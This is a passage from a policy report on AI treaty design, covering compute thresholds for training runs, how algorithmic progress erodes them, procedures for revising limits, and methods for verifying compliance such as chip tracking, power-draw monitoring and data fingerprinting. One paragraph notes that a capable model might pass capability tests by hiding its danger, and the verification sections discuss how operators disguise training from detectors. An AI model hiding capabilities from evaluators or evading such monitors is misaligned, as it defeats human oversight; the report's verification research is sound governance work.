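The agent makes plans and its developer rewarded it for success, so it partly matches the description of a long-term planner. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that plan over long periods far better than people, and eight hours is short by that standard. They don't specify how many hours or months count as "long". An inspector would probably place today's agent outside the ban but find it harder to classify a successor that managed a project for a year.

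An agent that takes more than 500 steps but has only 100 outside effects would break a 500-step autonomy limit if the regulator counts every step, and obey it if the regulator counts only outside effects. Ten such agents working together on one large project would have 1,000 outside effects in total, so as a group they would break the limit under either method.

| Basis of the class | Is the coding agent in it? | What the answer depends on | When the developer can know |
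|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, by the words alone | No | A judgement about extinction | Never with certainty |
| Outcome, with the presumption | Yes, if trained under the treaty without permission | The treaty's limits | Before training |
| Capability | Yes for contributing to AI research, no for running it | Which ability the law names, and honest test results | After training |
| Design | Probably not yet | The meaning of "long" and "sufficiently capable" | Partly before training |
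| Autonomy | Yes or no | Which steps count | Before deployment |

Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions apply at different stages. A drafter could use each one at the stage where it works. The agency could ask about size and design when a developer applies to train a model, since both are known by then. It could add a finished model to the restricted class if capability tests showed that the model was more dangerous than expected. Limits on autonomy could apply to models already in circulation, since a rule about training would come too late for them.

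Such a law would still produce doubtful cases and should state in advance how to treat them. If a doubtful system stays lawful until an inspector proves it dangerous, the law depends on tests that a capable model may be able to pass by hiding the danger. If the system is restricted until the agency clears it, the burden falls on developers of harmless systems, who will want quick decisions and a right of appeal. Restriction by default makes more sense for a new frontier model than for the coding agent, which thousands of people may have used for months without harm.

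## Setting a computing threshold and keeping it current

If a definition is written in words, an inspector has to judge what a model can do, how far ahead it plans or which of its steps count. A limit on training computation leaves much less room for dispute. The developer has to plan the computation before training starts, because it determines how many chips to reserve and for how long. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the finished system's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those in advance, so they use computation instead as "an available proxy".

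Computation has worked as a proxy because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Critics doubt that this link is stable enough to base a law on. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so she expects fixed thresholds to fail. Her objection is mostly about what happens to a threshold over time, so how a treaty would revise the number matters a great deal.

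### Counting the operations in a training run

For most language models, two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per parameter. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula omits some smaller computations, which grow when a model trains on very long texts.

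DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from which DeepSeek built R1, is a useful test because its developer published the inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The active part has 37 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

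Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10²⁴ for the same model. The hardware offers a separate check. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main run, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same speed at 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, those hours would provide

2.66 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

so the chips would have worked at about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak. That is a believable rate for a large run, and the two sets of figures therefore support each other.

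An inspector who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eighteen times the correct figure and well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The rule therefore has to specify active parameters. It also has to define an operation, because developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster to process. Scher and colleagues would count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations, so that nobody could halve the total by switching to a less precise format.

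### What the drafts would allow

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 sorts new training runs into three bands. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, and runs below 10²² need no permission. A developer who plans a run between the two must first report it and provide all the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

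Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a declared facility, under the monitoring described in the next section. Scher and colleagues chose the figures to fit together. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half speed, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. The *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

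By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But nobody can scrap a model whose parameters are on thousands of computers. The agreement leaves such models in use and limits further training on them to 10²³ FLOP.

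That post-training limit also appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This draft has the same thresholds as the agreement but distributes power differently. Its executive council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, while the agreement's council starts with only the United States and China. The book's draft also lets a developer begin a monitored run if the agency has not answered within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. The agreement never treats a lack of response as approval.

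*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a ban on systems above 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, developers would have to show they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security. Miotti's ban is broader because it covers possessing and using a system above the limit as well as developing it, so models like GPT-4 would have been banned. But the draft leaves more of the institutional detail for later, since it only commits governments to negotiate an enforcement agency. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion for the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers mostly use.

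| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervised band | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁴ |
| Limit on post-training | None of its own | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Larger existing models | Illegal to possess or use | Legal to use | Legal to use |
| Who can block a routine change | Left to a future agency | The United States or China alone | A majority of a fifteen-member council |

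The two later drafts allow exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception may permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a smaller one. In the agreement, the head of the technical body must consider the activity safe, and either the United States or China can veto the exception. In the book's draft, two-thirds of the council must vote for it.

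Exemptions address the objection that a limit on computation would stop harmless weather or protein models, but they also make the rule depend on purpose, which it was meant to avoid. A developer could describe a project as medical and still train the model on general text, producing a general model with medical knowledge. An exemption would be safer if it depended on the training data and on tests of the trained model instead of on the product's name. Governments may still press for wider exemptions, as the United States pressed for looser rules on drone exports.

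### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Miotti expected governments to lower the limit over time and proposed a review at least once a year. Yet the 2025 agreement has the same 10²⁴ limit as the 2023 draft. Between the two, better algorithms and training data reduced the computation needed for a given capability, so the same limit allowed more capable systems.

If that computation falls by a factor *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 ÷ ln *r* years. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall, from a 2024 analysis of models released between 2012 and 2023. This gives

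ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

After that time, a developer could stay within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit and still match a model that had once needed 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale GPT-4 was the first to pass.

Most estimates that use newer models are higher. A month after the agreement appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported results for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of training computation used to reach that level fell. The median was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Allowing for other evidence, the post predicted about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A reader of the full version on the forum LessWrong thought the lower figures were reasonable for scores on standard tests but overstated progress in general.

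*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found a median of about tenfold, but its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold.

The 2026 estimate that best fits a training threshold comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and other trends in AI. Ho also led the 2024 analysis behind the threefold figure. Ho's best guess, which counts post-training as well as the main run, is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year. At the threefold rate, the same fall would take 2.1 years. The 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to 50-fold, and Ho admits that the numbers might be different on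 another day.

A more recent estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. It combines four measurements, which differ by more than a factor of ten. But the paper is about how quickly AI could accelerate AI research, so it gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation | Time for a tenfold fall |
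|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Running models as well as training them | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | Main training runs, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | All training, forecast for 2026 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ FLOP limit a little below the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released two years ago, in December 2024. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold each year, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If it falls tenfold each year, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would be enough. Either run would be legal if the inspectors approved it.

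*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can at first respond to falling computing requirements by lowering the threshold for the clusters they monitor. Later, developers may need so little computation that they can train a dangerous model on a small cluster nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, controls on computation would probably be infeasible. Cheaper hardware makes this later problem worse. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, sixteen H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $150,000 in 2028.

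All these rates are for a world without a treaty, and a treaty might slow progress. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms for this reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the limit on training may slow progress too. The paper compares old and new types of model, retrained at different sizes, and finds that the largest improvements grow with the size of the training run. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with several thousand at the frontier. If much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at larger scale, a limit on scale would prevent some further progress.

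A negotiator should not rely heavily on that result. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate to 100,000 times as much computation. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the progress. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a larger model generates training data for a smaller one. In an early example, a small model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the original training computation. If a treaty left today's largest models in use, developers could still use them to train smaller models this way.

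### How much margin to leave

Because the threshold erodes, its starting value determines how long governments have before they must change it. Suppose that, with the methods available when a treaty begins, dangerous capabilities would first appear in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody knows the real figure, and this one only serves to show the arithmetic. The time before a run at the legal limit could produce those capabilities would be:

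| Starting limit | If needs fall 3-fold a year | If needs fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year |

People who disagree about the limit may therefore disagree about the speed of progress, the point at which danger begins, or the value of the models they would give up. An opponent of the 10²⁴ limit can point out that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 without a catastrophe. This is good evidence that those models were not catastrophic as people used them. It is weaker evidence that a 10²⁵ limit would stay safe for several years, because later models trained with the same amount of computing will be more capable. Scher and colleagues defend their low limit partly as a buffer against such progress.

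Each tenfold cut in the starting limit gains one year of buffer if Ho's best guess is right, but it also rules out all the useful models that developers could have trained between the old limit and the new one. Someone who thinks the danger begins at 10³⁰ FLOP has little reason to accept that loss, while someone who thinks dangerous models may already exist will find even 10²⁴ too high.

### Computation outside the main training run

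A limit on the main training run also matters less if developers do more of the work at other stages. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. But the computation used to train frontier language models has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop.

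The drafts' limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would allow routine changes to an existing model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and 1 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is 10²³. The limit would stop larger changes. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and subtracting the 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3 leaves roughly 7 × 10²³ for the training that turned V3 into a reasoning model. That figure is crude because it is the difference between two rounded estimates, but it is several times the limit.

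The training limits don't cover the use of a model. A developer or customer can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but only 10²⁴ in one that computes much more for each answer. If so, a developer could obey the agreement's limit and still reach that capability. According to the paper, no existing threshold law attaches a duty to running a model.

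Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. They argue that governments should stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, because rules on running models would require much more invasive controls. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it does not help with a model that turns out to be more capable than expected when someone uses enough computing power on each answer.

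Governments could at least account for the extra computation when they revise the training limit. Under the agreement, the technical body may test models from supervised runs to decide whether the thresholds are still right, and its job includes tracking new ways of getting better performance from old models. Those tests would be more informative if they gave each model as much computation per answer as a determined user could afford, because a test that allowed only a quick reply could make an outdated threshold look safe.

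### The supercomputer limits that kept rising

The United States has already tried to control computing with a number that technology kept overtaking. In the 1990s it required licences for exports of powerful computers, and measured them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, the limits depended on the buyer's country. For a middle group that included Russia, China and India, they also depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. The US government's limits for that group rose as follows:

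| Change announced or in force | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, and all five increases came in the last two and a half. Officials raised it because ordinary business computers were becoming as powerful as machines that had once been rare, and requiring a licence for products on general sale abroad mainly hurt American manufacturers. Congress slowed the process with a 1997 law that required the president to wait 180 days before an increase for this group of countries could take effect, then shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

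The unit of measurement also became outdated. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the control system ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many smaller computers into one powerful cluster. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which weighted different kinds of processor differently. Under the new measure, the limit for the same group of countries started at 0.75 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations a second.

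Like the supercomputer limit, an AI threshold has to keep up with rapid change, but a ban on dangerous training has to lower its threshold over time. Officials raised the supercomputer limit to stop controlling products that had become common, and manufacturers welcomed each increase. When a government lowers an AI limit, some legal projects become illegal, so the companies affected have good reason to resist.

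The EU may come under pressure both to raise and to lower its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers keep using more computation, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier, and companies can fairly ask the Commission to raise it. But better methods also let smaller models reach the capabilities that first worried legislators, which is a reason to lower it. Before writing an updating rule, legislators should decide whether the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, which requires raising the threshold over time, or every model above a certain level of danger, which requires lowering it.

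### Changing the number quickly, and with consent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets governments use an "adjustment" to change how fast they phase out a listed chemical. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

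Adjustments let the parties tighten the treaty quickly. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, once common in spray cans and refrigerators, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Manufacturers helped by developing substitutes, which made each cut less costly than governments had feared. In practice the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so the possibility of a vote has served mainly to put pressure on holdouts.

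Changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules have been slower. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of such chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the attack, made its own proposal. In November 2019 the members adopted additions from both proposals by consensus, the first changes to the schedules since the convention began. They took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

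Novichok agents were illegal even during the delay, because the general purpose criterion already prohibited any toxic chemical held as a weapon. A ban on training runs has no equally good fallback, since the general prohibition of superintelligence in both MIRI drafts does not specify which runs would violate it. Until governments lower the threshold, a dangerous run below it will probably go ahead.

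In the EU, the Commission, which is the executive body, can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act. This kind of regulation takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The process is quick by treaty standards, but EU members have already accepted common institutions and courts, and the threshold imposes duties rather than a ban. The United States and China would be unlikely to give an outside official the same power over a ban.

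The emergency power in the two MIRI drafts is faster still. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of an undeclared cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Under the agreement, either the United States or China can therefore end the change alone. In the book's draft, the council first seeks consensus and, if it reaches none within 24 hours, decides by majority vote.

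The cost of a slow procedure depends on how far the necessary computation falls while governments deliberate:

| Procedure | Minimum or actual delay | Fall at 3-fold a year | Fall at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the MIRI drafts | None | None | None |
| EU delegated act, once adopted | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Montreal adjustment, once adopted | 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
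| Chemical schedules, 2018–2020 | 20 months | 6-fold | 46-fold |

The first three figures leave out the time spent preparing a proposal, so the real delays would be longer. Even so, the Montreal procedure would be tolerable at either rate if governments met every few months. The chemical procedure would be too slow at the tenfold rate. The agreement's two thresholds for new runs are a hundredfold apart, and the computation needed would fall by almost that much during one revision and by the full hundredfold after 24 months.

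Governments still have good reasons to insist on consent. A lower threshold can wipe out a company's investment in chips, and a rival might support one mainly to hurt that company. A government that loses an important vote may also leave the treaty, which would be worse than a late revision. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects their agreement against short-term pressure to relax it.

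But requiring consensus also makes the threshold hard to lower. If methods improve and the council cannot agree on a reduction, the threshold stays at 10²⁴ and provides less safety than it once did. A government that wants looser limits can therefore get them by vetoing every reduction as methods improve.

Drafters could remove that advantage by having the threshold fall automatically by a modest factor each year unless the council agreed to keep it where it was. Governments would consent to the whole schedule when they joined, as they did to the dated cuts in the Montreal Protocol. The technical body could recommend pausing the reductions if its tests showed that models of a given size had stopped improving, which might happen if the limits on research worked. Larger cuts would still need a vote, and extending the threshold to the computing used to run models would need an amendment.

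The size of the annual cut would be hard to choose. A threefold cut every year would lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years, almost to the level where supervision begins. A tenfold cut would reach that level in two years. Lowering the limit further would make it illegal to train models that a university laboratory can now train without permission in about a week, and inspectors would have to look for violations on clusters too small to declare.

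## Verifying limits on AI training

The amount of computation in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, their top speed, how close they come to it and how long they run. Manufacturers publish the top speed, but inspectors have to establish the rest from evidence about the hardware, because a finished model contains no reliable record of the computation that produced it.

Chips are easier to check than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas inspectors can count chips and governments can withhold them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors would track chips from the factory to the buyer, count them in data centres, check what they are being used for, and look for undeclared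 ones.

### Two studies of what states could check

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses deliberately difficult assumptions. It assumes that a developer could split a training run among many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to monitor small sites as well as large ones. It also assumes that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A verification scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

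Harack and colleagues found that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative technology, although some would require large investments in new equipment. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons would remain very hard to verify, for political as well as technical reasons. The study also found that governments could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to their security by starting research and policy work now.

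Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on a literature review, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis. Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, separates two tasks: checking that declared uses of chips are what the owner claims, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six layers of evidence:

1. security features inside the chips;
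2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure physical signs such as power use;
4. programmes for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

They think each layer could eventually verify compliance alone, so a government that cheated would have to defeat all six.

The studies agree on most of the engineering. Both predict that external devices will be easier to add to existing machines than new features inside chips. A new chip design takes years to reach the market, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A simpler device beside the chip can use older technology that both sides can inspect, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install one within months. Both studies also call for secure computing facilities that rival governments trust, and say the technical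 methods need more work.

The two studies differ on how small a project inspectors must be able to find. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, while Harack and colleagues assume that small data centres matter too. The studies also disagree about evidence from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing and interviews as full layers of verification, but Harack and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable to verify an agreement on its own.

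Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people work in this field. Miles Brundage co-wrote both studies, and Aaron Scher, who led the work on the 2025 draft agreement, co-wrote the Oxford Martin study. Other experts are less confident. The UN brief reports estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

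### Following chips from factory to buyer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and several small ones may be able to work together as one large one. The chip supply chain is narrow, which makes it easier to watch. Inspectors would first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then account for every later move.

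A chip can help verify limits on AI training by providing evidence of its location. A server at a known position sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area down, often enough to identify the country without revealing the building.

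The reply must carry a digital signature, made with a secret key inside the chip, to show which chip sent it. MIRI warns that current chips do not protect this key adequately against a well-resourced attacker. The method is therefore better suited to catching smugglers than to checking a government determined to cheat.

The United States is already moving towards location checks on chips to enforce its export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's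 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Less than three weeks later, Nvidia gave his account some support when it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

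This is a working form of chip tracking, but it was not built for a treaty. It covers one manufacturer and one group of customers, and the results go only to the US government, so China would have to trust American reports of them. A location check also doesn't show what a chip is doing, and it can't cover older chips that lack the necessary features, which inspectors would have to find in person.

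### Counting chips in data centres

Counting chips is the verification step that needs the least new technology. Inspectors would visit a declared site, compare the chips with the owner's list, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to check that no chips leave. MIRI compares this to the inspections under the START nuclear treaties and thinks that states could begin almost immediately. The main obstacle is getting governments to let foreign inspectors into buildings that may also house secret work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI machines away from other sensitive equipment, so that later inspections expose less.

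A count gives the inspectors an upper limit on what a site can do. Suppose that they find 10,000 H100s, which achieve 40 per cent of their top speed on average. In a day these chips perform

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations,

so they could pass the draft agreement's ban at 10²⁴ in three days. The count is enough to clear a small site, which could not train a forbidden model in any reasonable time. For a large one, it only shows that inspectors need to know how the owner is using the chips.

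### Finding out what the chips are doing

Cloud companies could provide some of this evidence now. The UN brief describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company checks the notice before it supplies the chips. The system is technically simple, but it depends on the cloud company's honesty and does not help when a government or developer owns the chips.

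A stronger method is to account for all of a data centre's work. Scher and Thiergart describe a register in which the owner records every job. Inspectors check some entries, for example by rerunning parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, and then calculate whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

The register has to be nearly complete. The 10,000 chips in the example perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a hidden run of 10²⁴ would use less than 1 per cent of the site's annual capacity. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account for more than 99 per cent of that capacity, including any time when chips were idle. As sites get larger, even a small gap in the records could conceal a large run.

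Sensors can narrow the gap, because training and inference use electricity differently. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's parameters, which inference never does, and its power use briefly dips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded its electricity use while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They then trained a program to recognise the patterns.

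Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. He recorded the owner's permitted work and had a program flag anything different, so inspectors would not need examples of every way to disguise forbidden work.

At a large site, one meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no shared rhythm because users send requests at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a program that follows the training rhythm even when it drifts, and tested it on simulated data (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

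Another approach is to limit the connections between machines. Copies of a model in training must keep sharing their updates, while copies that answer users have little reason to communicate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on a small scale with four Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Even image generation stayed below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second.

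That limit would make ordinary training of a large model hopeless. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each machine would have to send about 1.3 terabytes of updates at every step. At 1 megabyte a second this would take

1.3 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1.3 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 15 days, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

| Test in 2026 | What it used | Ordinary training | Training that the operator tried to disguise |
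|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | Caught at least 99% of the time for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one H200 | Flagged in at least 99.9% of five-second recordings | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | Caught in at least 96% of five-minute observations | At least 87% of runs caught within a day, against the hardest disguise |
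| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Network monitor on four A100s | Caught | The one low-communication method they tried was caught |

Disguises also make training less efficient. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that was hardest to detect required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. An operator hiding training would therefore need more chips or more time, and either would give inspectors more chances to notice.

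These are good results for a young field, but none came from a working data centre. Each probe test used a single chip, and Kimpson ran only a small model. The site meter may confuse training with other work that has a similar rhythm. None of the tests involved an operator who had studied the detector and kept adjusting a disguise until it worked, as a government would.

False alarms could be a serious problem at full scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off many monitors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but someone would have to test this approach on a real cluster.

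The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. When Kimpson left out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so inspectors would know something was wrong. But when the recordings included forbidden work, the monitor could later miss that work, and inspectors would have no warning. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording process as well as the probe.

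Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their monitor was software on the operator's own machines, so a real one would need protected hardware. Their limit also works best against the long first training run. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, with a smaller amount of conventional training, and may need much less communication. MIRI suggests a more drastic solution, chips that can only do inference, but manufacturers would have to design them specially.

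### Checking a computation without exposing the model

A sensor can show that a site is probably training something, but not which model or how large. To learn that, inspectors need evidence about the computation itself, and no company or government wants to hand over its model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this purpose. With the joint facility that Harack and colleagues propose, a check would work roughly like this:

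1. The device sits on the data centre's connection to the outside world and calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of all the data that goes in or out. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. Nobody can realistically work back from it to the original.
2. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, and the company keeps the data. The company can read everything on the inspectors' line, so it knows that only fingerprints are leaving.
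3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The company sends the matching data, with the model and program it says it used, to an isolated facility that both sides have inspected. A computer there calculates the fingerprints again, which shows whether the data is the same.
5. The computer repeats the work, compares the result with the original output, and checks the program against the rules. The inspectors learn only whether it passed.

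The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If the company has misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 will include at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent,

however many records there are.

Some recent chips can do part of this job without an extra device. A feature called confidential computing protects data while the chip processes it and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Inspectors can check the statement without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues think states could introduce this quickly because the chips are already on sale. But inspectors have to trust the manufacturer, and according to the UN brief, some governments could probably defeat the protection. The external device avoids the need to trust the manufacturer, since neither side has to rely on a processor it can't check.

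*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, describes three ways to keep the repeated work secret. The company could do the work in an enclosure that the inspectors control, or the inspectors could do it in one that the company controls. The company could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favors isolated facilities for now and presents these proofs as an alternative for when they mature.

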